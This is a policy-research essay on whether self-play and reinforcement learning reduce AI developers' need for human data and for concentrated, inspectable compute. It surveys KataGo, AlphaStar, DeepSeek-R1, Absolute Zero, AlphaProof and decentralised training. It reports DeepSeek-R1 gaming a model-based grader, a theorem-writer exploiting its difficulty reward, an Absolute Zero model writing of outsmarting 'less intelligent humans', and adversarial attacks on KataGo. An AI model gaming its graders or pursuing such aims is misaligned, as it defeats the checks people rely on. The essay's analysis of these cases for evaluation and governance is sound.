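This history only partly supports the case for government controls on computing power. In 2017, few organisations could have gathered thousands of suitable chips, and a limit on chips would have stopped most of the others. Two years later, stopping KataGo would have required a limit that covered a group of 27 GPUs. Leela Zero would have been even harder to stop, because its chips were in volunteers' homes. Self-play suits this arrangement because each computer can play its own games and send in only a short record of the moves.

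Secrecy might have delayed the spread, but DeepMind's papers contained enough detail for outsiders to rebuild the system.

### Where human data still helped

Self-play worked less well on its own in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar, published in 2019, first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to put it above 84% of ranked players. It then trained against a league of other agents and ended up above 99.8%. Throughout, DeepMind discouraged it from straying too far from human play. In DeepMind's tests, versions that learned without human data were much weaker.

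One reason is that an untrained program making random moves in StarCraft almost never stumbles on a sensible plan, which requires gathering the right resources, constructing the right buildings and training an army. The program finds out whether a plan worked only thousands of actions later. A random game of Go, by contrast, always ends with a winner after a few hundred moves.

MuZero had the same difficulty with Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game in which the player has to complete a long series of moves before scoring any points. It scored zero, while a human tester scored 4,753. Later programs did much better by exploring more systematically, so human examples are only one way to get past a difficult start.

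Designers can also supply human knowledge through the grader. OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in 2019 without learning from recorded human games. But its designers rewarded it for intermediate achievements such as earning gold and killing opponents, so it didn't have to discover that these were useful.

Diplomacy raises a different problem because a player who can't find allies will usually lose. In this board game about the great powers of Europe, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. In 2021, researchers at Facebook trained a program called DORA to play without using any human data. It was better than people at a two-player version. In a seven-player version without negotiation, its way of playing was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games, and it did poorly among them.

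Cars that learned to drive only by meeting copies of themselves might all learn to keep left, which would work until one of them drove on an American road. This problem doesn't arise in a two-player game such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an opponent's unusual habits can't make a perfect player do worse. But when success depends on cooperation, a program has to know what its partners expect, and it can't work out which of several workable conventions people have adopted just by computing more.

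Meta therefore used a great deal of human data to build Cicero, its 2022 Diplomacy program. Cicero's language model learned to negotiate from messages in about 40,000 online games, and its planning stayed close to how people play. In 40 games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Cicero and AlphaStar relied on human data for different reasons. AlphaStar used recorded human games mainly to avoid searching blindly for a strategy, so a better method of exploring might replace them. Cicero had to learn how people behave, and that information can only come from people. Many products, including assistants and negotiating agents, are more like Cicero than AlphaStar in this respect.

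### Blind spots in superhuman programs

A program can beat every human champion and still make mistakes that an amateur would notice. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo. The opponent, which ordinary amateurs could beat, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

In the most successful attack, the opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated its stones as safe until it was too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the attack and used it to beat a KataGo program in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

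KataGo was vulnerable partly because self-play teaches a program about the positions that arise in its own games. If neither side tries to surround a ring, the network gets little practice at defending one. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program, also learned unevenly through self-play, picking up many sophisticated ideas before it understood ladders, which are simple capturing sequences that human beginners learn early on. Training on human games might not have solved KataGo's problem, because experts seldom build such rings either.

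The weakness was also hard to remove. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, and in 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different type of network. Each defence gave some protection against known attacks, but newly trained opponents could still win.

KataGo had played millions of games against itself, and the problem did not show in its record against people. The researchers found it by training an attacker, which required running KataGo's network repeatedly. They could do this because the network was public. Testers of a closed system would need the developer to give them similar access and enough time to repeat the search after every attempted repair.

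Blind spots matter most in systems that have to withstand deliberate attacks, such as a program that guards a computer network. They are little reassurance to anyone worried that a system could do harm. KataGo still beats almost anyone who doesn't know how to exploit its blind spot, and a hacking program with a similar weakness could still break into most of its targets.

### The conditions for self-play, and the levers they favour

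People can write down the rules of Go completely, so a program can generate all the experience it needs by playing itself, and nobody can stop it by withholding data. When the rules of a task are known, controls on computing power are therefore more useful than controls on data. Controls on data are more useful when nobody knows the rules, such as those that determine how a new mutation affects a virus.

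A simulation also has to take little enough computing that developers can run it millions of times. Physicists know the laws that govern a protein's atoms, but calculating how it folds from those laws alone usually takes far too much computing. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned instead from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades. Controls on chips are most useful when a large developer can afford to run a simulation but a small one can't. Once a simulation takes as little computing as KataGo's, those controls keep few people out, and the case for resilience becomes stronger.

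The third condition is that the game has a clear winner. A Go program can score its games automatically, so its developer doesn't need vendors who sell tasks and graders. If success depends on judgement, as in writing a good legal brief, a developer needs people to define it or check it. Governments can then impose requirements on the vendors, and evaluators can examine what the graders rewarded. Evaluation access is still valuable when there is a clear winner, as KataGo's blind spot shows, but testers then learn more by attacking the finished system than by reading its scoring rules.

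Hacking and making pathogens more dangerous, two of the threats that most worry governments, lie at opposite ends of this range. Hacking is a lot like Go because a developer can copy the target software, run the copy many times and check automatically whether an attack succeeded. Controls on outside data are therefore unlikely to hold back hacking ability for long. Making a pathogen more dangerous is much less like Go because it still depends on laboratory results that a government can restrict.

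## Does self-play work for language models? Evidence from reasoning models

A Go program can start from random moves because every game ends with a winner. A language model that started from random text would almost never produce a valid proof or a working program, so a grader would have nothing to reward. Developers therefore start from a base model that has already learned from human text. They still have to decide whether people should also supply worked solutions, questions, or just a grader.

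### Human questions and automatic grading

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that a model can learn to reason at length without worked solutions. The paper describes two models built on the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. One of them, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without a stage of training on reasoning examples in between.

At each step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. (Mechanize's figure of 64 attempts doesn't match the paper.) A program scored the attempts by comparing final maths answers with reference answers and running code on test cases. It also gave credit for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek then calculated each attempt's advantage over its group and updated the weights, as in the bug-fixing example. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts.

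DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as it learned to go back over its work. DeepSeek hadn't trained it to do this, although the base model's pretraining text probably included many examples of people correcting themselves.

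R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek brought people back into the training process to make R1, the version it released as a product. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek later trained the model on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were correct solutions from an earlier version of R1, and the rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks.

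The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model by more conventional training.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, problems solved | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests, human competitors beaten | 58.7% | 80.4% | 96.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs fixed | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts recalled | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% |
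| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate on open-ended requests | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero did far better than V3 on competition problems, where a program can check the answer. It was hardly better at fixing real bugs, partly because testing the fixes takes so long that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on this task. It did much worse on open-ended requests until DeepSeek added other data and graders based on human preferences.

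DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, which covers 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounts for $202,000 of this. The total leaves out staff, failed experiments and the base model, V3. DeepSeek says training V3 took about 2.8 million hours on the same type of chip, so the reasoning stage added only about 5% to the chip hours.

People also wrote most of the questions. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 for reasoning, including exam and competition problems, real software bugs and multiple-choice science questions. It had a model write test cases for the programming problems, but checked them against programs that people had submitted and kept only those that accepted correct solutions and rejected faulty ones.

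### Problems the model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also removes the human-written questions. Its Absolute Zero Reasoner is a single language model that invents short programming tasks and then tries to solve them.

Suppose the model writes a program that doubles a number and adds one, and chooses 3 as the input. A code executor, a tool that simply runs programs, finds that the output is 7. The model can then practise three types of task:

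- Deduction: given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it. Any input that works is correct.
- Induction: given a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. The executor tests it on pairs that the model hasn't seen.

The executor also filters out unusable tasks by rejecting programs that crash, use forbidden software packages or give different outputs when run twice.

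The model earns a reward for setting good tasks as well as for solving them. If s is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the reward for proposing it is:

reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1; otherwise 1 − s

If the model solves a task in two of eight attempts, the success rate s is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. With seven successes the reward would be 0.125, and with eight it would be zero. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards to tasks that the model only just manages to solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

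They compared the result with models that other teams had trained on human-written problems. All the models started from versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores are average percentages on standard tests.

| Model | Starting version | Human-written problems | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, untrained | – | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
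| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | General | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| CodeR1 | Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero | Coder | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The best version of the Absolute Zero Reasoner scored 1.8 points higher overall than Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best model trained on human problems. But it started from a version of Qwen specialised for code, whereas Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general version. When Zhao and colleagues used the general version too, their model scored 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero. Models trained on human maths problems also remained better at maths. These results suggest that self-set tasks were about as useful as tens of thousands of human ones, which is still remarkable for a system trained only on short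 programs.

Larger starting models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Training the model to set better tasks made only a small difference. When Zhao and colleagues prompted it for tasks and trained it only to solve them, the overall score was 1.4 points lower than when they trained it to do both.

"Absolute Zero" also reports that a version of its model based on Meta's Llama wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One odd passage is weak evidence of a dangerous goal, but it is a reason to inspect such training, because no person had chosen the tasks that led up to it and an outsider could find it only by reading the rollouts.

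### Self-play in formal mathematics

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Developers can use this checker as a nearly perfect grader for mathematics, a much larger subject than short programs.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, went furthest in doing without human examples. A program drew random geometric diagrams and worked out everything that followed from each, producing about 100 million theorems with proofs. DeepMind trained a small language model from scratch on these. The model learned to suggest extra points and lines, often the hardest step in a geometry proof, while a separate program did the routine deduction. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. It needed no human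 proofs or text, but people had written its rules of deduction.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced later that year, covered algebra and number theory but relied more on people. DeepMind first trained it on code, mathematical text and human proofs in Lean. A language model then translated about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal statements, since each problem allowed many translations, and AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove them. At the 2024 Olympiad, it and a newer AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems, which would have earned a silver medal. People had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days.

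For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variations written by a second model, which itself never improved. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a limitation. Bailey, Wen and colleagues trained one model to write theorems and another to prove them. When they kept the theorem-writer fixed, the prover soon mastered most of the theorems that the theorem-writer could produce.

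Training the theorem-writer causes a different problem. If it earns rewards only for theorems of the right difficulty, it learns to write convoluted ones that do little to improve the prover. In one run, more than 80% of its theorems ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", and the conclusions grew to almost ten times their normal length. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves that self-play can expand the set of proved theorems exponentially if theorems are well connected to one another. Chen and Li also had to add a measure of diversity to counter the tendency toward convoluted theorems.

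Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the guide, which scores each new theorem for clarity and relevance to a problem that the prover hasn't solved yet. The theorem-writer's reward is the product of that score and a difficulty score. They compared the system with ordinary reinforcement learning on 3,323 problems. Ordinary training never solved 1,346 of them, and self-play with the guide eventually solved almost 10% of those.

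After 6.3 million attempts, their 7-billion-parameter prover had also solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter one. But the large model had only four tries at each problem, while the small one had trained on the same problems through weeks' worth of attempts. The comparison shows that practice can make up for size on a fixed set of problems, but not that the small model is generally better.

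The system still depended on problems written by people. Self-play did no better than ordinary training when Bailey and colleagues removed the guide and stopped showing the theorem-writer the unsolved problems, which came mainly from school and university mathematics. The system also depended on human judgment, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving. The researchers wrote the guide's instructions by reading the theorems it rated highest and working out what was wrong with them.

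Bailey and colleagues point out that outside formal mathematics, a model that sets its own tasks would also have to supply the environment and the grader. Developers already generate some environments automatically, but many of the open tasks that Prime Intellect checked were faulty.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The "zero" in these systems' names refers only to the later stages of training. Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens before Zhao and colleagues began training it further. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, all from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't include these answers on purpose, but OpenAI has accused it of copying.

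Without this pretraining, the Absolute Zero Reasoner couldn't have written its first valid program. People also built the executor, chose the three types of task and decided which software packages to forbid. These contributions took far less work than writing 50,000 problems, but they determined what the model could learn.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the human text too. They started with two untrained models. A generator writes programs in a very simple language, and a learner tries to predict each program's output one byte at a time. The generator earns rewards for programs that push the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving, a sign that the learner is building on something it can learn. Rewarding difficulty alone wouldn't work, because random noise is as hard to predict as anything and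 teaches the learner nothing.

The learner got steadily better at predicting real text, images, music and speech, although it had never trained on any. It had picked up general patterns such as copying and repetition. Cowsik and colleagues explain its limits with an equation:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ F^β + C ÷ P^γ

N is the size of the model, F is the amount of information about the particular world it has to predict, and P is the amount of general structure it has learned from. The other letters are constants. More self-play increases P, so the last term shrinks. Self-play can't teach a model facts about the world, such as the capital of France, so it doesn't change F, and the third term stays the same however many chips the developer uses.

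These models had fewer than 25 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading system, and predicting text slightly better is far short of being able to answer questions. On text and code, they also did worse than models trained on human-designed artificial grammars. The experiment is still important because it separates two things that human text provides: general patterns and facts. Computing power might one day replace some of the patterns, but the facts have to come from outside the model.

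### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started a dispute by arguing that the abilities models show after reinforcement learning are largely present in the base model already. If so, the human text the base model was trained on limits what self-generated data can achieve.

They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then:

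pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A made-up example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A on each attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B on each attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Training seems to have tripled the model's ability when it gets one attempt at each problem. But the base model does better with 256 attempts, because it occasionally solves problems that the trained model no longer solves.

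Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. They concluded that training makes a model more likely to use methods it already has, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation was different because a student model could learn new methods from its teacher.

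*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern from an experiment that cost about three dollars. Training raised the success rate with one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered the rate with 64 attempts from 0.667 to 0.633. This is weak evidence for a result the paper calls "decisive", because the drop would amount to a single problem on a test of 30.

One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that trained models do better than base models at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Lucky guesses matter in maths but can't explain the programming results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues had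 also checked the base model's answers to some of the hardest maths problems by hand, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems.

Others argue that the training was too short or used the wrong problems. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a project that trained a model for much longer and reported that it solved problems the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which a base model had several skills but had never combined them. Reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, and the combinations carried over to other tasks.

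In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain that ordinary reinforcement learning gets stuck because a model learns nothing from problems it always fails. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find problems at or just beyond its limit, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of test problems the models solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for their base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered that share by 0.5 points.

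The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) summarises a 2025 attempt to reconcile them, which found that reinforcement learning adds abilities when pretraining has left room for improvement and the problems are hard but not out of reach. This fits most of the results, and it means that the base model determines where self-generated practice can begin but not exactly how far it can take the model. Nearly all the public experiments used small models and fairly short runs, so the limit may be looser at the leading companies. Even if training only makes a model more reliable, that can in practice enable it to complete long tasks, where small failure rates add up.

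The dispute also bears on data filtering and model evaluation, two controls that governments might use. Filtering dangerous material out of pretraining should make it harder for reinforcement learning to produce the missing ability, because a model that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. But Cai and colleagues needed only 20 worked solutions per round to get past such a barrier, so a developer with access to an unfiltered model might get past it easily. Evaluators should give a base model hundreds of attempts, since an ability that appears once in 200 tries may become routine after a round of training that takes little compute.

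### Model collapse and how to avoid it

Training on generated text can also make a model worse. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Unusual material disappeared first, and by the ninth generation the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

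This decline was much smaller when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, then tested what happens when developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, the error after n generations is the error of the first generation multiplied by:

- n, if each generation's data replaces the last
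- 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if the data accumulates

After ten generations, the error is ten times as large in the first case but only 1.55 times as large in the second, where it never exceeds 1.65 times. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

Model collapse is unlikely to stop developers, because they have no reason to discard the human text they already hold. For the same reason, the risk of collapse gives the owners of that text little power over developers. Owners of new text have more power, because old archives don't cover recent events.

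Reinforcement learning has another protection, since the grader rejects wrong answers before they can build up. But it can still make a model's answers less varied. When Bailey and colleagues used a common training algorithm, their prover began giving nearly the same answer every time, so it solved each new theorem either on every attempt or on none. This left the theorem-writer with no reward to learn from. The researchers had to change the algorithm to keep self-play going.

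### From checkable problems to open-ended work

Mathematics shows what models can achieve when their answers can be graded reliably. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems into formal language and days of computing to solve them. By 2026, leading models were solving open problems, whose solutions were not in any training set. The companies don't disclose how many of the practice problems were written by people, so these results are better evidence for training on checkable problems than for self-play in particular.

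Progress has been harder where no program can check whether an answer is good. DeepSeek used models as graders for general requests, and R1 learned to exploit one of them, so that its score from the grader kept rising while its results in programming contests got worse. DeepSeek therefore used these graders only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. It says reliable graders are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and scaling up pure reinforcement learning for them remains an open problem.

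*SARL* (2026) calls this the "bottleneck of verifiability". Researchers are trying to get around it. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most self-play for language models has been in maths and programming, and tries to extend it to spotting false statements. One set of models writes the examples and another learns to detect the errors. This makes an open-ended problem more checkable, but a model might learn to find the errors that other models invent and miss the ones people make.

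Research is a harder case because a model can test whether code runs, but experts may need years to settle whether a question was worth asking. In the first round of tests by Kapoor and colleagues, reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote, in the same year that models were solving open mathematical problems.

This boundary can move. Bailey and colleagues observe that models have become much better at judging proofs written in ordinary language, and that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their answers imperfectly. A grader may only need to be right often enough, and hard enough to fool, for a model to keep improving. R1's training suggests that making the grader hard to fool is the more difficult of the two.

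### Which of the three claims holds, and where

The table shows how well the evidence supports the claims that models need less human data, less data from other organisations, or no outside data at all.

| Domain | Less human data? | Less data from others? | No outside data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the rules |
| Olympiad geometry | Yes | Yes | Yes, given the rules of deduction |
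| Short programs and formal proofs | Yes | Mostly, after pretraining | No |
| Everyday software work | Partly | Not yet | No |
| Writing, research and other work that takes judgement | Little evidence | No | No |

There is strong evidence that models need less human data for tasks where a program can check the answer. R1-Zero learned from its own attempts instead of worked solutions, and the Absolute Zero Reasoner did well without human-written questions.

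A developer with a good base model also needs less data from other people in these fields, though Bailey and colleagues still needed human-written problems as targets. Most such problems are public, so the people who wrote them can't easily withhold them. Companies still buy tasks and graders for longer and messier work.

No general language model has learned without outside data. AlphaGeometry did, but only in one branch of mathematics and with hand-written rules, and the models that Cowsik and colleagues trained without outside data are tiny. All other models still depend on the human text their base model was trained on. But any developer can download a capable base model with open weights, and then no longer has to ask the owners of that text for anything.

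## Does computing power stay scarce and visible when models train on their own output?

Supporters of compute controls expect the controls to last because a developer who downloads a base model still needs chips to train it further. They assume that better models will keep requiring more chips and that outsiders can detect and measure large training efforts. Reinforcement learning tests both assumptions because it uses computing power differently from pretraining.

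### Ord's estimate

The main public estimate of how much reinforcement learning gains from extra computing comes from two charts that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots o1's score on the AIME maths competition against the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the computation used for each answer. Both show computation over a hundredfold range on a logarithmic scale, and the points on each lie close to a straight line.

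Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the slopes. A hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many powers of ten:

increase in reinforcement learning = (increase per answer)²

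To match 100 times more computation per answer, a developer therefore needs about 100², or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning. Ord's own readings of the chart give a somewhat lower figure. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,000 times more. A later OpenAI chart fits the 10,000 figure better. The score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase across the training of o1 and its successor o3.

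Ord also compared models at different answer lengths. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other tests. But OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so this comparison is consistent with the rule but doesn't really test it.

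The data come from one company and mostly from one maths competition, and Ord read them off published charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that such slopes often depend on details outsiders can't see.

Earlier studies suggest, as a rough estimate, that 100 times more pretraining, about the difference between successive GPT generations up to GPT-4, improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times more computation per answer. By Ord's rule, matching that improvement would take a million times more reinforcement learning computation. One reason for the gap is that pretraining corrects the model at every token, while a pass or fail at the end of a long rollout provides very little information.

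### How large reinforcement learning has become

Developers could accept such poor returns at first because they were spending so little on reinforcement learning. The table shows how this changes as spending grows.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training computation (pretraining = 1) | Effect on the total of ten times more reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.1 times as much |
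| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 2 | 5.5 times as much |
| 1,000% | 11 | 9.2 times as much |

Published figures are spread across most of this range. DeepSeek's reasoning stage for R1 added about 5% to the chip hours. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the budget for all training after pretraining at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. According to Digital Applied, Cursor used more computation for the later training of its coding model Composer 1.5 than the base model's pretraining had taken. But *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open model, reports that pretraining took most of the chip hours.

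These shares also depend on the unit. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the middle of each range, a FLOP of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as one of pretraining. If reinforcement learning used half of the FLOP, it would use two-thirds of the chip hours, so a threshold in FLOP understates how many chips a developer needs.

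In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. He expected that spending 10 or 100 times more on reinforcement learning would bring another jump or two in reasoning ability, and that further gains would then no longer be cheap.

### Evidence since the estimate

Research on smaller models supports the idea that returns eventually diminish. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits scores to an S-shaped curve:

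score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose the score starts at 20%, the ceiling is 80% and B is 0.5. The model scores 50% when C equals M. Multiplying the computation by 100 raises the score to about 75%, and multiplying it by 100 again raises it only to about 79%. The middle of the curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so OpenAI's charts can't show where the ceiling is.

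The same research also gives a reason for optimism, because the curve depends on the training method. Epoch AI notes that the improved method had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used for R1. If OpenAI similarly doubled its slope, the 10,000 in Ord's estimate would fall to 100. However, the experiments used far less computation than o1 or o3.

Nobody can safely extend these curves very far. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an S-shaped curve and a straight line both fitted its results almost perfectly. Forecasts were reliable up to twice the computation in maths, but less reliable in programming and planning. Ord's warning concerns computation increasing by thousands or millions of times.

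Commercial results since 2025 look better for reinforcement learning than Ord's warning might suggest. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that for 18 months its models improved only through later training. Cursor used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for Composer 1 and reported steady gains, although on its own private test. In 2026, leading models began solving open mathematical problems. But companies don't disclose how much of this progress came from reinforcement learning rather than better pretraining or longer answers, so Ord's rule could still be right.

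*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a mathematical model to find the best way to divide a computing budget among training stages. Pretraining gets the largest share, while the share for reinforcement learning first rises as the budget grows, then falls. This suggests that developers won't keep moving computing power into reinforcement learning indefinitely.

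Ord is probably right that the cheapest gains are over, because a developer that spends equally on both stages would have to spend 5.5 times as much in total to scale up one of them another tenfold. The figure of 10,000 is too uncertain to base a law on.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't clearly favour controls on chips. Needing so much computing power means frontier developers will want all the chips they can get. But by the same rule, a rival with a tenth of the leader's reinforcement learning could match the leader's scores by using about three times as much computing power on each answer. The extra expense may not last, since Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year.

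### Why rollouts don't need one large site

In pretraining, each group of chips processes part of a batch of text and works out an adjustment to every weight. All the groups then combine their adjustments before starting the next batch. The adjustments take up as much space as the model itself, so the chips need very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that computers with ordinary home connections would need about 5,000 years to train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way.

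To generate a rollout, a group of chips needs only a task and a copy of the model. It can work alone until the rollout is finished, then send back the text. A rollout of 50,000 tokens is about 200 kilobytes. The adjustments to a model's trillion parameters, at four bytes each, come to four terabytes, or 20 million times as much.

The training site has to keep sending out new weights, but this is manageable because chips can generate useful rollouts with a copy that is a few updates old, and each update changes the weights only slightly. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained a model with about a trillion parameters. The changes at each step compressed to a few gigabytes, and clusters in the United States and Europe generated rollouts without a direct connection to the training cluster.

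Most of the computation can therefore happen away from where the weights change. In INTELLECT-2, a project by Prime Intellect, the computers generating rollouts did 80% of the computation, compared with a quarter in the earlier worked example. The share was higher partly because Prime Intellect discarded every group in which all the rollouts received the same score. An inspector who visited only the training site would have missed most of the computation, and spreading a run across sites could also make it easier to hide.

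### How far decentralised training has got

Developers have also pretrained models over the internet. For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect had each group of computers train separately for about 38 minutes, then spend seven minutes combining the results. The model did about as well as a conventionally trained one that used a similar amount of computation. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* describes the later model as the first of its size to be trained by reinforcement learning on computers around the world, with anyone free to contribute computing power.

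Two projects in 2026 also opened pretraining to anyone. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports results competitive with those of some older models trained in ordinary data centres. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics chips, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days. The table compares these runs with Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI knew of in 2025.

| Run | Type of training | Parameters | Computation |
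|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Pretraining | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| INTELLECT-2 | Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | Not given |
| Covenant-72B | Pretraining | 72 billion | Not given |
| Pluralis-8B | Pretraining | 8.6 billion | About 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Grok 4 | Both, by one company | Not public | About 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

The figure for Pluralis-8B is based on 6 FLOP per parameter for each of its 500 billion training tokens. Grok 4 used about 19,000 times as much computation. Even the largest decentralised runs that Epoch AI counted in 2025 used only about a thousandth of what Grok 4 did.

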